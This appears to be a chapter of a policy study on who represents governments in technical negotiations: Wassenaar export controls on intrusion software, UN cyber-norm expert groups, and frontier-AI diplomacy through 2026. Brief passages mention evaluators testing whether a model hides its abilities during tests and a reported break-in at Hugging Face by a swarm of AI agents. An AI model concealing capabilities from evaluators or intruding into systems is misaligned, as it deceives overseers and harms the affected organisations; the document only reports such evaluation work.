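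The December 2016 meeting left the control on know-how in place but replaced the references to operating and communicating with intrusion software with the narrower phrase "command and control". The change was useful because a defender's tool may communicate with malware to study or remove it without directing an attack. Jim Langevin, the congressman who had led the campaign for changes, called the result "simply insufficient", according to Defense Daily. Moussouris called it a "bummer" in Abdollah (2016), *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools*.

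The American delegation tried again in 2017 under President Trump. Its two advisers now asked for exemptions based on the user's intent. In CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy*, Moussouris said arms control officials dislike such exemptions because they are easy to evade. A spyware company could claim that it was only reporting a flaw. She thought detailed examples from real incidents had persuaded the delegates anyway.

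Agreeing on definitions was about 90 percent of the work. Some countries counted software as "technology" and others did not, so the same exemption could cover a researcher's sample code in one country but not in another.

The members adopted the exemptions in December 2017. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) lists new notes and definitions for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". Both definitions limit the exemption to exchanges with the people or organisations responsible for fixing the problem, which makes the exemption harder for spyware sellers to misuse. Another note exempts software updates that a system's owner or administrator has authorised, unless they install intrusion software or the tools for it.

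| | December 2013 | December 2016 | December 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security researchers on the US delegation | None named | Two, for six months | The same two, for eighteen months |
| Definition of intrusion software | Broad | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Products controlled | Those that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it | Those that generate, command and control, or deliver it | The same, except authorised updates |
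| Know-how for developing it | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled, except for disclosure and incident response |

Symantec welcomed the result but still objected to the definition of intrusion software, which it considered the underlying problem. Commercial penetration-testing tools also stayed on the control list.

### The American rule of 2021–2022

The United States waited almost four more years to apply the controls. The Commerce Department published an interim rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, and a slightly revised final version that May. The rule adopted the Wassenaar wording and added a broad exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without a licence. They still need a licence for many government customers in countries that Washington considers a risk, and for any customer they know will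 use the items on a system without its owner's permission.

This second exception addresses the problem of 2013 much more directly, because it depends on the customer rather than the technique. The government could have written something similar in 2015 without any change in Vienna, as Van Diepen had hoped. But an American exception could not have helped the Polish researcher, who needed permission from Poland.

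### Why the text changed

Companies, researchers and Congress brought about the American change of position from outside the delegation, and Mulholland was one of the people who had testified. Pritzker announced the change three months before the specialists joined the delegation, so their work there did not cause it. Lobbying also helps to explain why the United States tried again, since a coalition of security companies and BSA (2017), a software trade association, publicly urged the new administration to do so in February 2017.

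Lobbying in Washington explains much less about the other governments, some of which had proposed the control they were now being asked to weaken. According to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*, more than half of the Arrangement's members belonged to the European Union. BSA said governments elsewhere shared its concerns, but it had an interest in saying so, and Van Diepen had heard no such complaints.

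Other members may have agreed because the exemptions changed little for them. People involved in the 2013 talks had told Just Security, a legal website, that they meant to control commercial surveillance systems, not the code that researchers exchange. Slides that the Wassenaar Arrangement used to explain the controls to outsiders already listed malware samples and reports of flaws as not controlled, and referred readers to British government guidance. For a government that read the text this way, the 2017 notes mostly recorded existing practice.

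The extra year probably mattered as well. If Moussouris was right about September 2016, the delegates had workable wording before the election but held back for political reasons. Those reasons no longer applied once the Trump administration had confirmed the American position. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack hit computers around the world and disrupted hospitals in Britain, which had proposed the original control. Moussouris cited it as an emergency in which investigators could not wait for licences, though there is no direct evidence that it changed any government's mind.

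The specialists' influence is most plausible in the details of the wording. Officials from State, Commerce and Defense had already agreed once to a text whose effects they did not understand, and the 2017 definitions distinguish reporting a flaw from selling spyware in a way the 2013 text did not. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, credited industry and researchers along with the agencies and foreign governments. But the claim that examples from practice persuaded foreign delegates comes from Moussouris herself, and outsiders cannot compare the drafts because the members negotiate in confidence.

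## Engineers, diplomats and the United Nations cyber norms, 2004–2026

By the time the Wassenaar members rewrote their list in 2017, governments had been arguing at the United Nations for 13 years about how they should behave in other countries' computer networks. In 2015 an expert group agreed on eleven voluntary norms, and governments have not agreed on a new one since. The UN's membership lists show that foreign ministries came to dominate the groups, but the ministries' share of the seats does not explain which groups succeeded.

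### How the expert groups worked

Russia first proposed in 1998 that the UN discuss information technology as a matter of international security, when the United States had a large technical lead. In December 2003 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to study the subject with a Group of Governmental Experts, a type of small panel the UN often uses for new security problems. Six of these groups worked on cyber security between 2004 and 2021.

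The Secretary-General chose which states had seats, spreading them among the world's regions, and each government chose its own expert. The first three groups had 15 seats each, the fourth had 20 and the last two had 25. The groups met in private, usually for four sessions of about a week, and could adopt a report only by consensus. China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States sat in all six groups. Only 44 of the UN's 193 members had a seat in any of them.

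In practice, the UN's governmental experts were officials whom their governments trusted to speak for them on the subject, whatever their training. Officially they worked "in their personal capacity", according to *Group of Governmental Experts*, a web page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The membership lists suggest that they were there for their governments. Over the four sessions of the 2014–2015 group, nine of the 20 governments sent more than one person, and Belarus sent three, all from its foreign service. A government can replace an official with a colleague, but not someone who is there for their own opinions. Many experts also brought advisers, so each seat was a very small national delegation. After the 2016–2017 group failed, the American, Cuban and Russian governments each published an explanation, which *Parabasis* (Tikk and Kerttunen, 2018) lists.

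### Counting the members

The annexes to the six groups' reports list each member's job title, and the counts below sort members by employer. Each state counts once, so if a government sent several people, the count uses whoever attended the most sessions, or the later person in a tie. Embassy and UN mission staff count as foreign ministry employees.

National security councils, police forces, cyber security agencies and the offices of presidents and prime ministers form one group, because governments moved responsibility for the subject between them. Communications ministries, telecoms regulators and national response teams form another. The 2021 list doesn't name a ministry for Uruguay's later expert, but her title, director of multilateral affairs, suggests the foreign ministry.

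| Group ended | Foreign ministry | Defence | Security body, police or leader's office | Communications or IT | Academic | Other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 (trade) | No report |
| 2010 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Short report |
| 2013 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Report: international law applies |
| 2015 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Report with eleven norms |
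| 2017 | 18 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | No report |
| 2021 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 (justice) | Report explaining the norms |

The foreign ministries' share rose from 47 percent in the first two groups to 80 percent in 2013, and was 72 percent in the last two. Britain's choices followed a similar pattern. It sent an official from the trade ministry in 2004, someone from its technical authority for information security in 2009, Cabinet Office staff to the next two groups, and Foreign Office diplomats to the last two. Estonia sent Linnar Viik of the Estonian IT College twice, then an undersecretary and legal adviser from its foreign ministry, then an ambassador for cyber diplomacy.

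The usual story is right about the direction of change but exaggerates how technical the early groups were. In 2005 only three of the eight members from outside the foreign ministries had jobs that clearly involved running or securing information systems: a Mexican police manager, a South African general and a Malaysian official. By the same rough test there were five in 2010, two in 2013, four in both 2015 and 2017, and five in 2021. The number of technical officials hardly changed, but the groups grew by ten seats after 2013, and the foreign ministries had eleven more members in 2021 than in 2010.

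The countries that sent technical officials changed. In 2010 France, Italy and Britain sent people from information security bodies. In 2021 every European member came from a foreign ministry, and the officials with technical jobs came from Jordan, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco and Singapore. Richer countries had created posts for cyber diplomats by then, while in smaller administrations the person who knew the subject probably still worked for the response team or the communications authority.

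Job titles are an imperfect guide to technical knowledge. India's member in 2013 and in 2021 headed a foreign ministry division for e-governance and information technology, and so counts as a diplomat here. The annexes also leave out advisers such as Eneken Tikk, a researcher who advised the Estonian expert in three successive groups.

### Similar groups with opposite results

The first two groups each had seven members from foreign ministries, and the last two each had 18. In each pair, one group failed to agree and the other issued a report. The number of diplomats therefore does not explain why some groups agreed and others did not.

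Meeting time does not explain the groups' different results either. The first group met for 20 working days and the third for only 15, but the third agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology. That conclusion, in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2013), became the basis for most of the later work.

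In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2005), the Secretary-General blamed the first failure on "the complexity of the issues involved". Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar's *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues* (2021) said more bluntly that the Security Council's permanent members would not agree on a direction and few other governments cared. Tiirmaa-Klaar was Estonia's expert in the last group, so she had a stake in its reputation, but her account of the earlier groups does not flatter anyone in particular.

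Cyberattacks then made governments care more about the issue. In 2007, during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded Estonian news sites, online banks and government pages with traffic for three weeks. At one point Estonia had to restrict its international connections so that people in the country could keep using essential services. Similar attacks accompanied the war between Russia and Georgia in 2008. The second group started work in 2009.

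The group's members agreed on a text of only 18 paragraphs, published as the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2010). Tiirmaa-Klaar writes that they allegedly discarded a longer draft at the last minute. They recommended more talks about norms, exchanges of national views and help for poorer countries. The report was thin, but it kept the subject on the UN's agenda.

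The failure in 2017 also followed outside events. The group had a German chairman and considered several drafts, the last of them on the final day. The United Nations' official note, *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2017), gives no reason for the failure. Tiirmaa-Klaar attributed it partly to disagreement over international law and partly to the collapse in relations after Russia's interference in the 2016 American election. Russia had long wanted a new legal instrument, but Western governments feared it would justify censorship and said existing law was enough.

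In 2021 the same argument was still unresolved, but the American resolution that created the group called for a separate annex in which each government could set out its own view of the law, so the common report did not have to reconcile them. The annex was one of the last points in dispute. The group also had a competitor, a larger working group that had adopted its own report two months earlier, and another failure would have made the small groups look useless.

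### Power grids and emergency response teams

The eleven norms are in paragraph 13 of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015). They are voluntary, and the members wrote that norms do not limit anything a state may already lawfully do. Later that year the General Assembly agreed by consensus to call on all states to be guided by the report.

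Under one norm, governments should not harm the information systems of another state's authorized emergency response team, the specialists who coordinate the defence when an attack spreads. They also should not use their own team for attacks. The two halves depend on each other, because a response team will only tell its counterpart abroad which machines are infected if it believes the counterpart is not collecting the information for spies.

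Under another norm, a government should not carry out or knowingly support an operation that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, or impairs its services to the public. The norm applies only when the operation is contrary to the government's "obligations under international law".

If one country's intelligence service hides software in another country's power grid but nothing stops working, the operation has not damaged or impaired anything, and the norm does not clearly cover it. If the service cuts the power during a war, its government can argue that the grid was a lawful military target and that the operation was therefore not contrary to international law. If it cuts the power in peacetime, the norm applies, but the victim still has to show who did it. The same report cautions that tracing an attack to a state's territory may not be enough to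 attribute it to that state, and that governments should substantiate their accusations.

The norm on response teams has no such legal exception, and its scope is clearer because a government can announce which team is its authorized one. Under a third norm, a state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb malicious activity coming from its own territory.

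Michele Markoff, a State Department official who sat in all six groups, told a workshop in Geneva that the idea of peacetime norms grew out of the arguments about international law (Markoff, 2016, *Prepared Keynote Remarks of Michele Markoff*). Her Chinese and Russian colleagues had pointed out that most state activity in cyberspace happens in peacetime. She then began to ask whether additional, voluntary rules would make peacetime more stable. Of the norms that resulted, the United States had "long championed" those on critical infrastructure, response teams and requests for help. Other governments had pressed for others, including one on stopping the spread of malicious tools, a problem that the Wassenaar members were tackling through export controls.

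*The 2015 GGE Report*, an outside analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, supports her view of American influence. It described the norms on infrastructure and response teams as an American success in a document that otherwise recycled much of its language. The earlier reports also support part of her account. In 2010 the members mentioned infrastructure in general terms. In 2013 they added exchanges between response teams and help in creating them, and in 2015 they asked states to leave the teams alone.

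Markoff said much less about preparations in Washington. She mentioned "a series of discussions" inside many governments and at the UN, but not which American agencies took part or who first suggested protecting response teams. Officials who dealt with attacks every day, such as those on Homeland Security's response team, had an obvious reason to want this protection. But the evidence that they influenced the American position is circumstantial, whereas the ozone memoranda show who wrote what and when.

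The membership lists weaken any claim that a specialist member was responsible for the norm protecting response teams. India's expert in 2010 was a senior director of its national response team, but that year's report did not mention such teams. When the members adopted the norm in 2015, none of them came from a response team. If technical officials supplied the idea, they did so by advising members from home.

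### Were the diplomats the problem?

Tiirmaa-Klaar listed the growing professionalism of the members among the reasons groups succeeded. Some participants remembered a "positive tension" in the early meetings between technical and policy people, in which the policy people showed that they also had something to offer. The 2015 report contains a compromise that required diplomatic rather than technical skill. Chinese experts had long argued that citing the law of armed conflict would legitimize fighting in cyberspace, and an objection of this kind kept the law's name out of the text. The members instead listed four of its principles (humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction) and added "where applicable".

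Diplomats also made the norms known to governments that had never had a seat in the small groups. When the first working group open to all states met in September 2019, members of those groups brought dossiers to defend what they had already agreed. Most of the newcomers said they did not want to start from scratch.

Critics argue that the diplomats agreed on words that commit governments to very little. Tikk and Kerttunen, who advised national experts in the failed group, found few definite measures against the military dangers that had brought the subject to the UN. The members had concentrated on routine transparency and cooperation, and the two researchers criticized them for blurring the relationship between norms and law. It is hard to say what a norm adds if it only forbids what the law already forbids, and if it goes further, the members should have explained how far.

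Tikk and Kerttunen described the groups as a highly politicized forum where agreement on the main issues was possible but never assured. They thought the groups never had a real prospect of settling the hardest security questions. They also thought the recommended measures, though dull, would solve most cyber security problems if governments carried them out.

The wording suggests that much of the vagueness was deliberate. The drafters knowingly qualified the infrastructure norm with a phrase about international law to leave room for military operations that their governments considered lawful. The 2010 group, the most technical of those that produced reports, also wrote the least specific text. This is weak evidence, since its members were starting almost from nothing, but it does not suggest that engineers would have written tighter rules.

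Of the last group's 25 members, 18 were from foreign ministries, but the group addressed problems that someone who handles incidents for a living would recognize as real. Much of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) explains the norms one by one. Under the norm on requests for help, the members suggested a standard form for requesting assistance and a reply that would acknowledge receipt and give a timeframe. They also wrote that a state that learns of an attack from its territory should take reasonable steps to stop it, but they did not expect it to monitor all the traffic in the country.

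But the guidance is as voluntary as the norms, and each state still decides which of its infrastructure is critical, with hospitals, water supplies and elections given only as examples. One country could therefore treat another's election database as critical when the owner had never listed it, or the reverse. The 2015 members also did not describe any rehearsal like the British trial inspections. They could have asked two response teams to practise a request for help and seen where it stalled. More technical officials would probably have made the most difference here, because the obstacle was practical and no major power had a strong reason to prefer vagueness.

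Legal specialists were also in short supply. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* called the 2021 conclusions on international law "both exceptional and cautious". The caution again came largely from disagreement among governments rather than a lack of lawyers. Estonia's expert in 2015 and 2017 had been her ministry's legal adviser, and Finland's expert in 2017 came from its legal service.

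### Working groups for every state

In 2018 the United States and Russia put rival resolutions to the General Assembly. The American resolution created the sixth expert group, while the Russian one created an Open-Ended Working Group, which any UN member could join. Western governments suspected that Russia would use the larger forum to reopen the argument for a treaty, but the chance to take part attracted many states that had never sat on an expert group. Both forums finished their work with agreed reports in the first half of 2021.

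Burhan Gafoor, a Singaporean ambassador, chaired a second working group from 2021 to 2025. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026), the UN disarmament research institute's history of the group, is based on 3,210 statements that governments delivered over eleven sessions. The delegates adopted three progress reports and, in July 2025, a final report, all by consensus.

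Their most practical achievement was a worldwide directory of contacts, so that officials know whom to call if they suspect a foreign attack. The expert group had recommended one in 2015, with contacts at both policy and technical levels. Delegates were divided much as before over whether to carry out the existing norms and law or negotiate something binding. According to *UN Norms*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, the final report "broke little new ground" and the 2015 agreement was the high point of the talks.

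Digital Watch, a service that follows internet policy talks, was harsher in *Breaking down the OEWG's legacy*. It criticised delegates for leaving coordinated disclosure of software flaws, hacking for hire and the protection of public infrastructure largely unaddressed. It also blamed the consensus rule, which let a few states block progress, and the poor access that technical experts and network operators had to talks open to every government.

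The delegates did agree in the final report on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. The proposal for regular talks with broad participation was older than the working groups. UNIDIR's *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026) traced it to the 2015 report, but the 2013 group had already recommended it in almost the same words.

### The Global Mechanism and its outside experts

The Global Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with a plenary in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. Decisions still need consensus. Its first chair, the Salvadoran diplomat Egriselda López, also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on governing AI.

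The main new feature is two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack skills or equipment. Their mandates mention the participation of technical experts and practitioners, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity dedicated thematic groups (DTGs) 2026*. This makes them the first part of the UN process that governments designed around expert advice. The groups are to report to the plenary, the only body that can adopt a text.

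Governments began arguing over who would run the groups before either had met. At the organizational session in March 2026, López proposed appointing two co-facilitators for each group, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and considering their technical expertise. The EU and many others supported her, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, but the session ended without agreement.

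The first substantive plenary, in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, did not end the dispute. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, an analysis from the EU-backed project EU Cyber Direct, describes the disagreement as one over what a "state-led" process requires when it has to make decisions between plenaries. Delegates nevertheless adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027 by consensus. *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026), a report from the Russian information security association NAMIB, records that Russian delegates again called for legally binding agreements.

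Of the 92 outside organisations that applied for accreditation, 50 failed because at least one government objected. The rules let a single government block an applicant without giving a reason, and the applicant cannot appeal. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reported that Russia had objected to 43 applicants, including universities and security companies. López can consult the objecting governments for up to three months but cannot overrule them, and by July none had withdrawn an objection.

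Joyce Hakmeh and Lea Kaspar work for two of the blocked organisations, so they are not neutral, but the figures are not in dispute. They argued that many of the excluded groups run or defend networks themselves, and that advice has little effect once a text has taken shape. Defenders of the procedure can reply that all governments agreed to it in 2025, and that states are responsible for national security in a way that companies and universities are not. That is a reasonable argument for letting governments take the decisions, but a weaker one for keeping a response team's engineers from attending, because observers cannot vote or block anything.

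Delegations also disagree about whether the same veto applies in the thematic groups. Some say informal meetings can hear a wider range of specialists. Others want uniform rules for all meetings, so that nobody can doubt the standing of what the groups produce. In July one delegate told the plenary that expert briefings would "enrich and not detract from" a state-led process, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*.

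However, a veto on accreditation cannot keep anyone off a national delegation. A government can bring an engineer into the plenary by naming them as an adviser, as the United States did with company staff in Dubai and two security researchers in Vienna. Hakmeh and Kaspar urged friendly governments to open their delegations to such experts. This mainly helps countries that already have these people and can pay for their travel. Poorer governments were relying on the UN to bring specialists to them, so they lose more when an organisation is blocked.

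### Training cyber diplomats

Help for poorer countries used to mean equipment and technical skills. By 2025 delegates also counted legal, policy and diplomatic knowledge as help, according to UNIDIR's *Capacity building* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies offers a standalone online course, *International Cyber Engagement*, which prepares officials and diplomats for these UN talks and begins with their history.

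Fellowships go further by helping officials attend. The best known, the Women in Cyber Fellowship, supports women diplomats and officials, largely from developing countries. At one meeting in March 2026, 34 of the 68 speakers were women, and López credited the fellowship with bringing many of them, according to Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. The proportion is much lower in nearly all other negotiations on international security.

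The number of speakers shows who was present but not whether anyone's position changed. Individual careers are a little more informative. Katherine Getao of Kenya's information ministry served on three consecutive expert groups. In 2015 she was one of five members who led the discussions on the draft report. Three of those five came from outside the foreign ministries, compared with seven of all 20 members. Moliehi Makumane advised South Africa's expert in 2021 and later co-wrote the research institute's chapter on capacity-building. A country with one or two people like this can take part in the drafting, but it loses most of its knowledge when they change jobs.

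The training mostly teaches diplomats about cyber security. EU Cyber Direct pointed to two other gaps. Engineers need to learn when in a negotiation their advice is useful and how to put it in terms delegates can use. Unless governments help more engineers develop these skills, most of the advice will come from well-funded organisations in Europe and North America. Many delegations also have no regular contact with the companies and response teams in their own countries, so they arrive without that knowledge. In July 2026, shortly before the plenary, the project brought diplomats and specialists together in New York for two days to practise working with each other.

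Some remaining obstacles are logistical. At the plenary, delegates asked for interpretation in the thematic groups and for clear timetables, which matter most to small missions. UNODA scheduled the first meetings of both groups for the same week, 7 to 11 December 2026.

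## Who speaks for states on frontier AI, 2023–2026

Governments have not opened treaty negotiations on frontier AI. They discuss it at a series of summits, in a network of government testing institutes, at the United Nations and, since 2026, in regular talks between the United States and China. Very few participants have instructions to negotiate a binding text, so "delegation" fits only loosely. The US-China talks probably matter most, but the two governments have named only a few of the people involved.

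### Four summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and published a list of the governments and organisations that attended, but not of the individuals. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended in their own right, as did the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. None of the texts from this summit or its three successors is binding.

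| Summit | Text | Major AI powers that stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU on the risks of frontier AI | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement by about 60 countries on inclusive and sustainable AI | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration by more than 80 countries on the benefits and spread of AI | None |

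In Dubai in 2012, company employees on the American delegation had to sign an agreement to represent the national interest. At the AI summits, companies represent themselves and make their own commitments. In Seoul, sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Governments let the companies choose the thresholds, whereas in Geneva the chemical companies' forum had advised governments, which then wrote the rules. A mixed delegation at least makes a government reconcile a company's view with its own before anyone speaks.

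The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report from a team led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. About thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated advisers. Editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The report resembles the joint ozone assessment that gave the Montreal negotiators a common starting point. The ozone researchers had their own satellites, ground stations and models, but Bengio's team works mainly from what companies and outside testers choose to publish.

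Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation to the Paris summit, three weeks after the change of president. Press reports beforehand said that technical staff from the American AI Safety Institute would not attend. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, but probably not because those staff were absent, since Vance objected to regulation in general. Britain, whose own institute was intact, also refused, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A year later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed that summit's declaration, presumably because it required so little.

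### Institutes that can test a model

Negotiators would most like to know about the models companies have built but not released. Outsiders see these only by invitation, and they may not be free to report what they find. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent part of October 2026 inside Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material. Even with access, its researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of what they saw.

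This is somewhat like managed access under the chemical weapons treaty, but that treaty still requires the inspected state to try to show that it is complying. Anthropic had no such duty, and a diplomat would have to take METR's conclusions on trust.

Britain probably has the strongest capacity of any government to test models itself. Its AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, some of them from the leading companies. By the end of that year it had tested more than 30 advanced models, several of them before release. Its staff test whether a model gives a novice useful help with laboratory work relevant to biological or chemical weapons. They also let models attack simulated computer networks, time how long experts take to get around a model's safeguards, and study whether a model might hide its abilities during a test.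 Other testers, including METR, use the institute's software. METR (2026) described its switch as a move from its own system to a widely adopted one.

No British law gives the institute a right to see a model. Companies grant access voluntarily and decide which version to hand over and when. The institute can therefore tell a minister a good deal about a model about to go on sale, but may know nothing about one a company uses only internally.

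The American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, tests models under similar voluntary agreements. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Even if every EU country is counted as a member, 158 of the UN's 193 states were outside the network. They included China, whose researchers set up a separate association of universities and laboratories in February 2025.

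Members of the network have run the same tests on the same models and compared results. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, they found that details of the set-up, such as how many attempts a model got, could change the outcome. The exercise resembles the Würzburg comparison of ozone models, but the head of UNEP could present the Würzburg results to treaty negotiators the same month. The AI network has no negotiation to report to, and China, which has the second-strongest models, is not a member.

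### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN's new scientific panel is open to the countries that the network leaves out. According to the United Nations, governments promised the panel in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly created it by resolution in 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years from 12 February 2026. The United Nations explains in an online guide that the panel writes an annual report and shorter briefs, and presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for all states.

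The members of the UN's AI scientific panel come from universities, companies and state institutes. They include Joelle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at Microsoft, according to the Canadian broadcaster CTV News. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, according to newpages.asia's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*.

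Guterres stressed in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that the members serve in their personal capacity. The UN's cyber experts officially did too, but the phrase means more here because three UN bodies reviewed over 2,600 candidates and the Secretary-General chose the list. A government can still influence a member who runs one of its institutes, and a company can still influence a member it employs.

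The General Assembly voted on the whole list of panel members at once and approved it by 117 votes to 2. The United States asked for a recorded vote and objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* from UNRIC, the UN's information office for western Europe. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, counted two members from the United States, although the US government voted against the panel.

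The closest precedent for the AI panel is the ozone treaty's technology panel, which also draws on company staff. But the ozone experts advise parties that have already agreed to give up certain chemicals, and a company that wants an exemption has a reason to show them its data. The AI panel assesses existing research, and companies have no obligation to tell it anything, so it will know least about unreleased models. It can still greatly help a government with no AI specialists, which would otherwise hear about the risks from a company's sales staff or a larger country's diplomats.

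The Dialogue is unlike a treaty conference in that its co-chairs, ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia, summarize the discussion instead of asking governments to agree on a text. The General Assembly planned the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026, alongside an ITU conference on AI, and the second for New York in 2027. Each government decides whom to send, and the smaller ones will often rely on diplomats they already have in the host city. As with the Internet Governance Forum, the informality makes it easy for governments to attend, but also to ignore.

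### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, the foreign ministry's director-general for North America, led the Chinese side, which had the usual mix of diplomats and officials from other ministries and agencies, in this case the science, industry and planning ministries and the internet regulator. It included no companies. The talks did not become regular, but that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

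In 2026 different officials took over the subject. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a new AI dialogue in Beijing in May. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. When the two sides met in New York on 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng led for China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered economic and trade matters first and AI in a single sentence at the end.

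Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote on 25 September, in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. By the next morning the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two leaders also agreed to a channel for AI safety incidents, and to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

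In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Yet on 19 November the US and Chinese leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" at their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest, but they did not define it. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

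Neither government has published a participant list for the dialogue. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Staffing matters because someone has to judge quickly whether an event is serious. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An official without technical help would have struggled to tell whether that was an attack, an accident or a failed test, and without an agreed threshold would not have known whether to warn Beijing.

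Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, collected analysts' views of such a system. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought it did not depend on trust, because the two countries shared vulnerabilities. He wanted named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. The precedents are poor. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore asked whether either side would use the channel effectively. The lack of a role for companies was also a serious gap, since a company's own engineers are likely to be the first to notice an incident.

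The channel is closer to the UN's directory of cyber contacts than to any delegation. The dialogue is harder to classify, because the people who lead it also bargain over tariffs and farm purchases. AI is now one issue in a large package, where a strong technical case can easily lose out. But Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, which the American biological weapons negotiators of the 1990s lacked.

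According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials also valued talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably see the same advantage in learning about the United States. A specialist who explains a testing method well may also reveal what a country's models can do, so both governments have a reason to keep their best specialists out of the talks.

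### Who writes the instructions

Nobody has released American instructions on frontier AI, so this account infers the arrangements from who appears in public. The Treasury leads talks with China, the White House science office led the delegation in New Delhi, and the State Department handles the UN. The Commerce Department employs the people who test AI models. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of Commerce's AI Safety Institute, left within weeks. That June the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included testing models for national security risks and guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The center is therefore supposed to both supply technical advice and defend the industry's position.

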